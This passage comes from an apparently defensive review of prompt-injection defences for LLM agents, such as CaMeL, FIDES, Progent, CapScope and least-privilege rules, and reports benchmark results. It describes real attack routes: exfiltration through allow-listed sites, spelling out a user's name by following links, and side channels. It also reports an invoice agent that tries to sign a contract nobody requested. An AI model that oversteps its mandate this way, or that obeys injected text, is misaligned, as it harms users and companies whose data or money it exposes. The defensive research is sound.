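Researchers have mostly tested these systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. *Adaptive Evaluation* reports that an agent based on OpenAI's o3 model completed 77% of the tasks with CaMeL and 84% without it. With CaMeL, no injection of the kind it is meant to stop was successful. The protection mainly adds to a developer's computing costs, because CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens.

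Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Without policy checks, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 succeeded against FIDES. Those 21 succeeded because nothing stopped the planning model from opening an untrusted variable and carrying on. With the checks on, no injections succeeded against either agent. The security came from the checks, and hiding text in variables mainly let the agent get more done under their rules.

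| GPT-4o agent, no attack | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policy checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent, policy checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, policy checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The table gives the share of tasks completed. Averaged over the four environments, policy checks cut the ordinary agent's completion rate from about 84% to 42%, which is roughly the drop caused by applying Biba's rules without refinement. FIDES raised the average to 50%. Policy checks didn't lower the ordinary agent's completion rate on travel tasks, because the policy let it use many of the travel tools after reading untrusted content as long as it revealed nothing confidential. FIDES did badly on those tasks mainly because GPT-4o had trouble working with variables. With o1, a model better at reasoning, it completed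 68% of them.

Better models will not remove all of the loss, because the policy causes many of the failures by design. Several banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy is meant to prevent.

An agent that avoids untrusted evidence can still make poorly informed decisions. In one banking task, the user asked the agent to change a password if it noticed a suspicious transaction. FIDES had hidden the transaction descriptions because they were untrusted, so the agent looked only at dates and amounts. It decided that a large payment was suspicious and changed the password. The agent followed every rule, and the benchmark counted the task as a success, but the agent had never seen what the payment was for.

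The count of zero also depends on the definition of an attack. AgentDojo's scoring recorded three successes against FIDES with policy checks, which Costa and colleagues reclassified after inspecting them. Across all the agents they tested, the excluded cases included attempts that the policy had blocked, actions that it allowed, and attacks that altered a text without changing what the agent did. They had reason to exclude these because FIDES does not claim to prevent them. But an attacker who wants to mislead the user would aim to alter the text.

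*Adaptive Evaluation* objects more generally that researchers had tested CaMeL, FIDES and similar systems almost entirely against attacks collected beforehand, a method that had made detectors look much stronger than they were. An adaptive attacker has fewer options against these systems than against detectors, because no wording can make the interpreter run a line that is not in the program. The attacker would instead look for a value that the policy should reject but accepts, or a route that the labels do not cover.

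*Adaptive Evaluation* also reports that Debenedetti and colleagues themselves found such routes in CaMeL, called *side channels*, which are implicit flows that reveal secrets. Suppose a program fetches a web page only if a confidential document mentions a merger. The request contains nothing confidential, but whoever runs the page can tell from its arrival that the document mentions one. FIDES does not close this route either, because it enforces *explicit secrecy*, which covers the data an agent sends but not what an observer can infer from its choice of actions. Costa and colleagues considered the stronger property, full non-interference, too restrictive, because an agent that had read anything secret could then use almost no tools with publicly visible effects.

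### Tasks that nobody can plan in advance

CaMeL's 77% partly reflects the kind of task in AgentDojo. A typical request is to pay a particular bill, and it is clear in advance that the agent must read the file and then send money. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan because of something it reads.

Costa and colleagues sorted the same tasks differently and found that in banking and Slack, more than 40% of tasks depend on the data. Both counts can be right, because a programmer who does not know whether an email requests a meeting can still write "if it does, create a calendar entry". The harder tasks are those in which nobody foresees the necessary action before the agent reaches that point, as when a shop's checkout page asks the customer to log in first.

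Li and colleagues built a benchmark of 60 such tasks in shopping, software development and daily life. Each requires the agent to follow at least one helpful instruction from a third party. They combined the tasks with various attacks to make 560 test cases. The table shows the results for GPT-4o. Progent is a system of permission rules for tools, while DRIFT starts from a plan but uses a second check to allow some departures from it.

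| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Share of test cases in which the attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |

CaMeL also completed no tasks with any of the three other models in the main comparison. Its perfect security record on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence for its defence, because an agent that never finishes a task is hard to misuse.

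The benchmark was unusually hard for CaMeL. Every task required replanning, so the result does not measure how often real users make such requests. Li and colleagues also instructed the agents to complete everything without asking the user for confirmation, because the agents kept stopping to ask. But asking is one of the main things a system like CaMeL can do when its plan no longer covers the task.

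Li and colleagues think training is a more practical defence. SecAlign's successor, which runs on its own model, completed 55.0% of the tasks, and attacks on it succeeded in 9.0% of cases. However, those attacks all used one well-known template, and Li and colleagues call them relatively weak against the latest models. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to the same defence, they succeeded in 96% of cases. A developer who expects determined attackers would probably still prefer a system that does less.

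Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, offer a useful way to sort requests by how much the user leaves open. The refund email could arrive under any of them:

| Type of request | Example | What the email can influence |
|---|---|---|
| Fully specified: the user gives the action and its details | "Pay 400 euros to this account" | Nothing about the payment |
| Parameters open: the user gives the action but not its details | "Pay the refund in the latest email" | The account and the amount |
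| Action open: the user leaves the action to the content | "Deal with the morning's mail" | Which actions the assistant takes |

Ma and colleagues attacked agents with injections that an automated attacker had improved by trial and error. The attacks succeeded much more often when the user had not specified the action. The researchers point out that a defence can restrict an agent to its intended actions without recognising attacks, but it needs a clear statement of those actions. Users often delegate because they do not want to write that statement.

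An agent can handle some open-ended requests by choosing from a fixed list of actions. Costa and colleagues suggest letting the quarantined model pick one of a few tasks, such as scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply or forwarding an email. Text in an incoming email can then influence which task the model picks, but can't add new tasks to the list. This works well if every task is harmless even when a stranger determines the choice. If the list includes "pay refund", the designer must still decide whether to believe the email.

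### A definition that a computer can check

Full non-interference rules out too much, so researchers need another definition of a secure agent. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) proposes one for leaks of private data.

Non-interference, applied to leaks, means that nothing an attacker observes depends on the user's secrets. Dongol gives the example of an assistant that tells anyone who requests a meeting when its user is free. The user wants this, but it violates non-interference because the reply depends on a private calendar.

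Dongol instead compares the real agent with an imaginary *reference agent*. Both follow the same plan under the same monitor, but the model in the reference agent never obeys untrusted content. The real agent is *relatively secure* if, whenever attackers can distinguish two possible values of the user's data, they could also have done so by sending something to the reference agent. An injection that makes the assistant reveal the calendar is therefore not a leak, because an ordinary meeting request would also have revealed it. An injection does cause a leak if it makes the assistant add a password-reset code, which the reference agent would never send to anyone.

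The main theorem is that every plan is relatively secure if a monitor permanently revokes every tool an injection could call as soon as the agent first reads untrusted content. It assumes that each injection causes a single tool call, that the model obeys injections on a schedule fixed in advance, and that the attacker sees the contents and order of the agent's messages but not their timing. Dongol checked the proofs with Isabelle/HOL, a program that verifies each logical step, in about 31,600 lines of formal text.

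The agent should lose its tool for sending messages as soon as it reads an untrusted email. If it keeps the tool until after it has also read a secret, the attacker's instruction can take effect before the tool is withdrawn. Biba's rule avoids the same delay by lowering a program's level at the moment it reads lower-level data.

Dongol also shows how approval can go wrong. Suppose a user approves a reply, but the monitor records only that the agent may send one message. An injected instruction can use that permission to send private data, which then blocks the reply the user wanted. If the user approves the exact text and the monitor allows nothing else, the instruction can't send the private data. An attacker who can observe timing might still learn whether the secret matched the approved text, but nothing more. For the same reason, a person who approves the refund should approve 400 euros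 to a particular account, not "a payment".

A monitor that blocks every action satisfies relative security, so someone has to check separately that the agent is still useful. The property can also miss leaks. Suppose an assistant lets strangers guess a secret PIN and tells them whether they are right. For any two PINs, some guess would distinguish them, so an injection that sends the attacker the entire PIN does not count as a leak. Dongol defines a stricter version of the property for cases like this.

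Dongol's work does not cover actions that do harm without revealing anything, such as a fraudulent refund. It also does not cover agents like those described at the beginning, in which the model reads the result of each tool call before choosing the next, because they have no fixed plan to compare them with. The proofs therefore strongly support a family of designs, but they do not apply to the assistant that most people would install.

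### What the guarantees assume

In systems that plan before reading, no email can add an action to the plan, and no value from an email can reach a place that the policy reserves for trusted data. This central guarantee holds however intelligent the attacker is, and it does not require an intelligent defender.

The guarantee holds only if every tool call passes through the monitor, the agent's memory does not carry untrusted text from one session to the next, and the plan matches what the user wanted. An agent that also controls an ordinary web browser can bypass the monitor, and a planning model can misunderstand a request even without an attacker.

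Most importantly, the labels must be right. CaMeL and FIDES treat the user's message as trusted, so any text pasted into it gains the user's authority, including an email that an attacker persuaded the user to paste. *Adaptive Evaluation* adds that in the deployed form of FIDES, data counts as trusted if a developer forgets to label it. Sources are also easy to mislabel. A company might trust its staff calendars because they are internal, but Dongol points out that a calendar that accepts invitations from outsiders contains text that outsiders wrote.

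## Limiting the harm a deceived agent can do

Labels can be wrong, and many useful tasks require an agent to act on text it cannot trust. A designer can prepare for this by assuming that the agent will sometimes believe a false refund request or obey a command hidden in an email. No part of the system then has to recognise the lie. The designer works out how much harm a deceived agent could do to the company, then restricts what the agent can do until that harm would be tolerable.

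### Least privilege and the confused deputy

The basic rule is *least privilege*, which means giving a program only the powers its task requires. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* traces it to a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder. An assistant that only summarises email does not need a payment tool, and without one it cannot make a payment, however convincing the forged approval it receives.

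The rule matters for agents because they are easily turned into confused deputies, programs that use their own permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. The term comes from a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy. Suppose a compiler is allowed to write to a computer centre's billing file because it records its charges there. A user who isn't allowed to write to that file asks the compiler to save its output under the file's name, and the compiler overwrites the bills.

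In *Authority Is Not a String*, Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026) find the same problem in coding agents. The software around the model runs with the user's privileges, but the model chooses which files to access and which commands to run. A stranger who influences the model can therefore direct the use of those privileges.

Removing unnecessary tools helps, but an agent can still use a necessary tool for things its task doesn't require. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes an agent that processes invoices, notices that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so that it can keep working. The supplier may be on the approved list and the price within the limit, but nobody asked the agent to sign a contract. OpenAI recommends tying an agent's authority to its task and requiring separate approval for new commitments. These limits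 also protect against mistakes an agent makes without being deceived, as in this example.

### A monitor for every action

A limit needs something to enforce it, which is the job of a reference monitor. *Adaptive Evaluation* lists three requirements from a 1972 study by Anderson:

- **It is always invoked.** If the assistant can also pay through the bank's website, a monitor that checks only the payment tool will miss those payments.
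- **It is tamperproof.** An attacker could persuade an assistant to raise its own spending limit if the assistant can edit the file that contains it.
- **It is small enough to verify.** An engineer can read the few lines of code that compare an amount with a limit. Nobody can do the same with a large language model, which makes a model a poor choice for the final check.

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a monitor that checks each tool call against rules about the tool's name and its arguments. In simplified notation, the rules for a refund assistant might be:

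```
allow read_email
allow pay when account in staff_accounts and amount <= 400
```

Progent blocks any call that no rule allows, and a rule that forbids a call overrides one that allows it. By default, the agent receives an error message explaining the refusal, so it can continue with the rest of the task. The monitor looks up an account number and compares two amounts without reading the refund email, so the story in the email cannot affect the result. It would stop a payment to a stranger's account but let a real employee collect 400 euros on an invented approval.

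Writing separate rules for every request would take too long, so a language model drafts them from the user's request before the agent has read anything untrusted. But the agent may find it needs more tools. In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. One item is to post a summary of recent emails on Slack, so the agent needs new permissions to read those emails and post there. One of the recent emails contains an order to forward the whole inbox to an outsider, which would also need a new permission.

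Progent handles these requests without trying to work out which are honest. The language model proposes new rules, and a logic program called an SMT solver checks whether they would allow any call that the old rules did not. If they would, somebody has to approve the change; otherwise Progent adopts it automatically. An email that deceives the model can therefore lead it to propose broader rules, but they won't take effect without approval.

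In their main tests, Shi and colleagues simulated a careless user by accepting every proposed expansion. The attack success rate still fell from 39.9% to 1.0% of attacked cases on AgentDojo, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another benchmark, ASB. The guarantee against unapproved expansion cannot explain these results, because the tests in effect switched it off. With only the first set of rules and no later changes, the rate on AgentDojo was already down to 2.5%, so most of the protection came from rules the model wrote before it saw any untrusted text.

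### Dangerous combinations

A designer can also restrict which powers an agent has in combination. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker needs all three to steal data through an agent, because they provide the data, a way to influence the agent and a way to get the data out. Removing any one of them prevents the theft, whatever the attacker writes.

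Willison's examples include a connector for GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It could read public problem reports, which anyone can file, read private code, and publish proposed changes. He thinks the ability to send data out is generally the easiest of the three to remove. He is suspicious of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because that is a failing grade in web security.

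The trifecta covers only data theft. An assistant that reads strangers' emails and makes payments can lose 400 euros without revealing a secret. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers this case with broader categories. Until developers can reliably detect prompt injection, the rule allows an agent at most two of three properties within a session: processing untrustworthy inputs, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change things or communicate externally.

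| Property that the designer restricts | Meta's example | Effect on an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy inputs | A coding agent that reads only material from vetted authors | Cannot easily get a message to the agent |
| Sensitive systems and private data | A research assistant whose browser has none of the user's logins | May mislead the agent but finds little to steal |
| Changing things or communicating externally | A travel assistant that needs confirmation before it books or pays | May mislead the agent but cannot complete a purchase through it alone |

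An agent can sometimes move from one row to another. For example, it might search the web first and then permanently switch off external communication before opening internal systems.

The refund assistant needs all three properties because it reads outside mail, has access to the company's money and makes payments. Meta says such an agent should not work autonomously and needs a person's approval or some other reliable check. The rule identifies the danger correctly, but the assistant's supervisor still has to find out whether the approval is real. Meta acknowledges that the rule does not prevent misinformation in an agent's answers, but considers this less serious.

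OpenAI analyses ChatGPT in terms of *sources*, which give an attacker a way to influence the system, and *sinks*, which are capabilities that become dangerous in the wrong context. A web page is a source, and the ability to open a web address can be a sink. Suppose a page persuades the assistant to put the user's bank balance into a web address on the attacker's server and open that address. The server receives the balance as soon as the assistant opens the address.

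OpenAI's Safe Url is designed to detect when information from a conversation is about to leave in this way. ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and tells the agent to try something else. The protection doesn't require establishing whether the page's story was true. It depends on recognising the information in the address, and OpenAI's description includes no figures on how reliably Safe Url does so.

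OpenAI compares an agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie or make threats, so the company's software limits how much any one customer can receive. The company can then employ people of ordinary judgement, because no customer's lie can cost it more than that limit.

### How a limit lowers the accuracy required

A short calculation shows how much difference a limit can make. Let *B* be what the company gains when the assistant pays an honest claim, *L* what it loses when the assistant pays a false one, and *q* the probability that a particular claim is false. If refusing counts as zero, the average gain from paying is:

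(1 − *q*)*B* − *qL*

This is positive only if *q* < *B*/(*B* + *L*).

The company owes an honest traveller the refund anyway, so *B* is the value of paying it immediately, such as the staff time saved. Suppose *B* is 50 euros and a successful attacker can take 20,000 euros. Paying immediately is then worthwhile only if the chance that the claim is false is below 50/20,050, or about 0.25%. If the software caps each claim at 400 euros, that threshold rises to 50/450, or about 11%.

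Suppose that 1% of incoming claims are false. Without the cap, an assistant that paid every claim would lose the company about 150 euros per claim on average. For the company to break even, the assistant would have to catch about three-quarters of the false claims without rejecting any honest ones. With the cap, the company would gain about 45 euros per claim even if the assistant paid every claim without judging any of them.

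This is a strong reply to the argument for superhuman judgement, but it depends on how common false claims are. Attackers who find out that the assistant pays everybody will send more false claims. If half of all claims were false, the assistant would have to catch seven in eight false claims even with the cap, again without rejecting any honest ones. People who see only the message do little better than guessing, so the assistant would need better evidence.

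A cap on each claim also does nothing about repetition. An attacker who gets fifty false claims of 400 euros through has taken the full 20,000. Limiting each customer's total helps only if the attacker cannot pose as many customers, so the company also needs a limit on everything the assistant pays out. With a limit of 2,000 euros a day, the attacker would need ten days to take 20,000, which gives the company time to notice, provided somebody checks the payments. (The attacker could also use up the day's allowance with five false claims and leave honest travellers waiting.)

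Some losses cannot be divided into small amounts. If an assistant sends a confidential file to the wrong person, a daily limit cannot undo the leak. OpenAI recommends considering the worst outcome an agent can cause before another independent decision is required, especially if that outcome is hard to reverse. For a serious leak, *L* stays large and the threshold stays close to zero, so the safest course is not to give the agent the file.

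### Progent against an attacker who adapts

The adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues defeated defences that had looked nearly perfect in earlier tests, so limits on tool calls need testing against adaptive attacks too. Narisetty and colleagues at LaunchSafe report a small test of Progent in *Adaptive Evaluation*. LaunchSafe builds its own security tools on the same general approach as Progent, and the study has not been peer reviewed.

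They used a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, both as the agent and as the model that wrote Progent's rules. They took eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo environments, combined them with all the injections for that environment, and ran everything three times. Their adaptive attack described the malicious action as a harmless step that somebody had already authorised, to get the model to write a rule allowing it. The table shows the share of attacked cases in which the attacker succeeded.

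| Environment | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent did well, but the adaptive attack was probably weak, because it succeeded less often overall than the standard attack it was meant to improve on. Narisetty's team suspect that the gentler wording, chosen to get past the rule-writing model, also made the agent less likely to follow the injected instructions. The office results don't help assess Progent, because the model ignored the injections there even without a defence.

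Shi and colleagues had obtained similar rates, between about 0.5% and 4.2%, with their own adaptive attacks on GPT-4o. Together, the two sets of results still fall far short of what Nasr's team did to detectors. Narisetty's team used one attack template on one small model, and did not try automated optimisation or attacks that use only tools the rules already allow. This last kind matters most for the refund assistant, because a false claim for 400 euros, payable to a real employee's account, needs no new permission.

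In the attacked cases, Progent also reduced the share of users' tasks that the agent completed from 45.2% to 27.1%, and it required about 15 times as many model calls per task.

### Whose authority an action needs

A task may need a dangerous power at only one stage. If the agent has that power throughout, an attacker can exploit it at any stage. Bouras and colleagues address this with CapScope, which gives each agent in a team its own permissions.

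In their example, a developer asks a team of coding agents to fix failing tests. One agent runs the tests and another edits the code. An attacker has tampered with a test so that it prints an official-looking notice that a security key has changed, with instructions to install a new one, which the attacker controls. The agent that runs the tests may believe the notice, but it has no permission to edit code, and the agent that does has not read the notice.

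CapScope sets the maximum permissions for the whole task before any agent reads the project's files, using only the developer's request and the files' names. The coordinating agent can then pass on some of these permissions but cannot add to them. Bouras and colleagues compared CapScope with three simpler arrangements. They planted malicious instructions in five kinds of text, including documentation and test output, and ran each arrangement 75 times.

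| Permissions | Runs in which the injected action took place | Successful repairs | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 seconds |
| A fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 seconds |
| Rules written for the task and shared by all agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 seconds |
| CapScope: separate permissions for each agent | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 seconds |

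The fixed list made almost no difference because the injections asked for ordinary actions, such as writing to a project file, that no sensible list would forbid. CapScope did not make the model better at resisting the injections. An agent attempted the injected action in 34 of the 75 runs, and CapScope blocked it in all but three. In the remaining cases, an agent can receive broader permissions than it needs, or injected text can influence how the coordinating agent assigns permissions. The test covered only one model and five small programs with one bug each, so CapScope may work less well on large projects.

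Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Conflux*, propose that an action may go ahead only if everyone who influenced it is authorised to take it. For example, if Ava asks an agent to copy a status from Ben's report into a customer's record, both Ava and Ben must have permission to update that record. In the refund case, the colleague's email influences the payment, so the rule blocks the payment unless the colleague is allowed to release money, whether or not the department head approved the refund.

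A reliable record of who wrote each message can distinguish an authorised person's message from an attacker's identical one. Under this rule, an agent loses authority as it reads material from more people, so the order of its work matters. It could pay the bills it is already authorised to pay before opening strangers' emails.

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt used 351 symbolic cases to test three ways of deciding who had influenced an action. In 208 of these, the task could be completed securely. In another 48, checking only the requester's permissions would let somebody else exceed their own permissions.

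| Whose permissions the system checks | Secure tasks wrongly refused | Vulnerable cases allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Only the person who made the request | 0 of 208 | 48 of 48 |
| Everyone who might have written the information | 35 of 208 | 0 of 48 |
| Everyone who actually contributed | 0 of 208 | 0 of 48 |

The results suggest that accurate records can remove much of the downside of caution. But this test didn't use a language model, and the paper's AgentDojo runs only covered reading information, so neither shows how well Conflux would stop a live attack.

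Its security proof also assumes that the records include everyone who influenced the agent. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt describe a case where this assumption fails. An attacker who controls a message gateway deceives the agent by delivering a genuine message from a trusted person and withholding one that contradicts it. The records name the real author of the delivered message but omit the attacker, who wrote nothing.

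### The work of setting limits

Somebody has to decide what each agent may do. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees depend heavily on correct and complete rules, and that people make mistakes when they write them by hand. Language models can make some of these decisions, but they make mistakes too. In two of CapScope's seven unsuccessful repairs, the model that set the permissions had left out the one needed to edit the faulty code. Li and colleagues found that Progent also completes few of the tasks that can't be planned in advance.

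Rules that are too loose can go unnoticed until somebody exploits them. Willison describes several cases in commercial products. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general-purpose agent, could by default send data only to sites on an approved list. The list included Anthropic's own service, so researchers at PromptArmor had the agent upload the user's files to the attacker's account there. The browser in Google's coding tool Antigravity had a similar list, which included a site where anyone can set up a page that records incoming requests.

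Anthropic had also restricted which web addresses Claude could open. Claude could not put private data into an address it made up itself, but it could follow links on pages it had already opened. Ayush Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and persuaded Claude to spell out the user's name by following them one at a time. He also obtained the user's home city and employer. Anthropic said it had already found the problem itself, and it stopped Claude from following such links. The new rule has an advantage over a detector because no wording could get around it in the same way, but somebody first had to discover that the old rule was too loose.

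### Adoption in mainstream products

Installation is not the main obstacle to wider use of monitors. *Adaptive Evaluation* treats adding one to an existing agent as a solved problem, at least in prototypes, because Progent can run as a separate program between an agent and its tools.

By late summer 2026, mainstream products had adopted some of these limits, mostly on outgoing data. In June, OpenAI began offering Lockdown Mode to ordinary ChatGPT users. It restricts network requests that could carry private information to an attacker, but OpenAI warns that malicious text can still affect the accuracy of answers. The mode is optional, and OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, says it is meant for people at higher risk who will accept some loss of function. Willison welcomes it because its rules do not rely on an AI system's judgement. He infers that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly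 protect data against a determined attacker.

In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new sessions of its coding agent, Claude Code, on most plans, so that the software decides whether an action can go ahead instead of repeatedly asking the user. In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models running in this mode.

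Willison wants more independent confirmation. He imagines a software package whose instructions tell the agent to download some model files before running the tests, using a tool that steals data. The instructions look like thousands of legitimate ones, and he doubts that any version of auto mode could catch them. He plans to put more effort into running agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

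## Deception that breaks no rule

The software package that Willison imagines is dangerous because downloading files is part of a coding agent's job. Every useful agent is allowed some actions, and an attacker who can profit from those actions doesn't need to break a rule. This is the most serious objection to the view that structure is enough. Even if a reference monitor enforces its policy perfectly, using correct labels, somebody may still lose money or end up believing something false.

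### Three harms within the rules

When the user asks only for a summary of the refund email, CaMeL guarantees that the email cannot add a payment. But the summary may still repeat the false approval, and a user who believes it may release the money themselves.

CaMeL is not meant to prevent this case. Debenedetti and colleagues, as quoted by Schlichtkrull, exclude attacks with "no consequences on the data flow". An email changes a program's *control flow* if it changes which steps the program takes, and its *data flow* if it changes which values reach which tools. The false approval changes neither, because the program runs the same steps and sends the summary to the same screen, with only the wording of the summary changed. The exclusion is reasonable, since CaMeL's interpreter can check where a sentence came from and where it is going, but would need a fact-checker to tell whether it is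 true.

Labels can still help a little here. The software records that the summary came from a stranger's email, so it could display the claim as "the sender says the department head approved this". That statement is true even if the sender invented the approval, and the user can see whose word they would be relying on.

Suppose a user wants a shopping agent to buy a particular pair of headphones from the cheapest shop, and the policy allows one payment of up to 100 euros to any shop. A fraudulent shop offers the headphones for 60 euros, the agent pays, and nothing arrives. The agent stayed within the limit and ordered only what the user wanted, but the user has lost 60 euros. A list of approved shops would keep out most fraudsters, but also many small honest shops.

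Suppose a refund assistant's rules allow it to pay up to 400 euros to a staff account. If an employee invents an approval for a refund within those rules, the assistant will pay it. The limits on amount and recipient both work as intended, and the company may be slow to discover the loss because its records show an ordinary refund that passed every check.

### Shopping agents on fraudulent websites

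In *ScamWorld*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents fall for this kind of fraud. They rebuilt 363 reported scam websites, including fake shops, rental listings, investment schemes and pages that steal passwords, and added 53 legitimate sites for comparison. They gave agents based on six models ordinary requests, such as booking a rental, and counted an agent as deceived if it took the final step, for example by paying.

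The agent was deceived in 11% of runs with GPT-5.6 Luna, the lowest rate, and 35% with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the highest. Agents went ahead in 28% of scams that asked for a payment, but in only 2% of those that asked for passwords, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet. Paying is the only one of these actions that a shopping agent's policy has to allow.

The models seem able to recognise most of the scams that deceived them. When the researchers asked them whether each site was legitimate, the models identified 97% of the scams, and 95% of the sites that had deceived them earlier. In 45% of the runs in which an agent was deceived, it mentioned a specific risk before going ahead. One agent questioned a 150-dollar deposit to a private owner, which according to the site would not count towards the rent, and then paid it. In tests on three of the models, adding a one-sentence warning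 about scams to the user's request reduced the deception rate by 24 percentage points and task completion on legitimate sites by only 3 points.

Agents that expressed a concern and went ahead anyway usually gave the user's request as their reason. Some treated a spending limit as consent to fees the user had never heard of. A monitor could prevent this mistake by requiring approval for any fee or payee the user has not named. *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces* (2026) describes related tricks, such as unrequested extras and prices that change during a purchase, and finds that safety instructions in the prompt often fail to stop them. Ordinary code could compare the final bill with the user's order and reject any extras or price changes.

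Such a comparison doesn't help against a shop that charges the advertised price and sends nothing. Agents went ahead in 31% of such scams. The real rate may be higher, because Wu and colleagues made sure every scam site showed some sign of the fraud before the final step, and they had to add the sign themselves for about half of the sites. But four of the six models were smaller, cheaper versions, so the strongest models might do better. The study had no human participants, so it cannot show whether a person would have been safer.

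An agent can avoid a dishonest seller if there is an honest competitor. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market in which customers' agents search for restaurants or building contractors, message the businesses' agents, and pay. The researchers, most of them at Microsoft, then let some businesses cheat in their descriptions, using tactics including a fake Michelin listing, invented reviews, false warnings of food poisoning at nearby restaurants, and prompt injections.

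Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by any of these. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also mostly resisted, although a strongly worded injection had some effect on Gemini. Injections often made GPT-4o and two small open models send every payment to the cheat, and false claims that contained no instructions also won it extra business. All these models are now old, and the results suggest that resistance to crude boasting increases as models improve.

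Even the better models had a weakness that a seller could exploit without lying. The business that made the first proposal won the order 60 to 100% of the time, while the one that made the third almost never did. Bansal and colleagues conclude that the agents were taking the first acceptable offer instead of comparing offers. A structural rule could probably correct this by having the software collect several proposals before the model sees any. The rule would remove the advantage of speed, but the model would still have to choose between an honest description and a false one.

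### Where the question of truth returns

If a company wants its assistant to pay refunds that people request by email, untrusted data must influence a protected action. Under Biba's rules, this requires an endorsement.

Let *e*(*u*) stand for whatever the endorsement step lets through from an email *u*. This might be a request to pay 400 euros to a particular account, or nothing at all. If the email can affect protected actions only through this step, then for any two emails with *e*(*u*) = *e*(*u′*):

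A(*t*, *u*) = A(*t*, *u′*)

Full non-interference requires this equation to hold for every pair of emails, but here it holds only for pairs with the same result at the endorsement step. An urgent tone or a hidden command therefore makes no difference unless it changes what gets endorsed at that step. But a false request that passes the endorsement step has the same effect as a true one.

CaMeL and a similar system, RTBAS, can ask the user to endorse an action. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* points out that the attacker can then try to deceive the user, and that people tire of constant approval requests. The request may also lack the evidence needed to answer it. A box that reads "Pay 400 euros to this account?" does not show whether the department head agreed, so a user who clicks "yes" may know no more than the assistant did.

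A developer can have a model endorse the request instead. But if the model's only evidence is the email, the attacker only has to write a convincing report of an approval. *Adaptive Evaluation* calls such tasks the deepest open problem for structural defences, because nobody has a principled account of which ones can be made secure.

Somebody must also decide which data to label as trusted. A single email can contain a colleague's own words, a quoted reply supposedly from the department head, and a supplier's invoice. If the software gives the whole message one label based on the colleague's account, it trusts the quoted reply as much as the colleague's own words, whoever wrote it. The same thing can happen between agents. If a developer has labelled all internal messages as trusted and a research agent summarises a web page for a payment agent, the page's claims reach the payment agent as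 if the company had made them. *Adaptive Evaluation* predicts that real deployments will fail at boundaries like these, and finds that none of the systems it surveys specifies the labelling fully enough.

Writing the policy takes judgement as well. A seemingly objective rule, such as allowing purchases only from shops rated above four stars, still depends on the reviews being genuine, and a fraudster can write fake ones. A 400-euro limit reflects somebody's estimate of how often colleagues lie and how much the company can afford to lose.

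These decisions matter a great deal, but they do not seem to require superhuman ability. An administrator can make them before any attacker's email arrives, take time over them, consult colleagues and correct mistakes later. Deciding whether the expense system or the inbox is the better record of approvals is also much easier than deciding whether a particular email is true.

### Approvals that isolation suppresses

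A designer could avoid endorsement by never letting outside text influence a payment. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian object that such an assistant will ignore the department head's approval even when it is real. They add that isolating a single important email can make a task impossible, because agents often learn things partway through that should change what they do, such as whether an approval has arrived or expired. Schlichtkrull similarly calls persuadability "a feature, not a bug". An agent gathers information to act on it, so the difficulty is knowing which information should not persuade it.

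Isolation can even cause a wrong payment. If the department head approves a refund on Monday and withdraws the approval by email on Tuesday, an assistant that cannot take the email into account will pay anyway. A designer can deal with this by letting untrusted text stop a payment but not start one. A false withdrawal then only delays a payment, although an attacker could delay many payments this way.

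Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian give CaMeL as their example of isolation, which is only partly fair because CaMeL can pass values from an email to the payment tool if its policy allows that. Their complaint does hold for strict policies, and it is consistent with CaMeL's failure to complete any of the tasks that Li and colleagues designed to require replanning.

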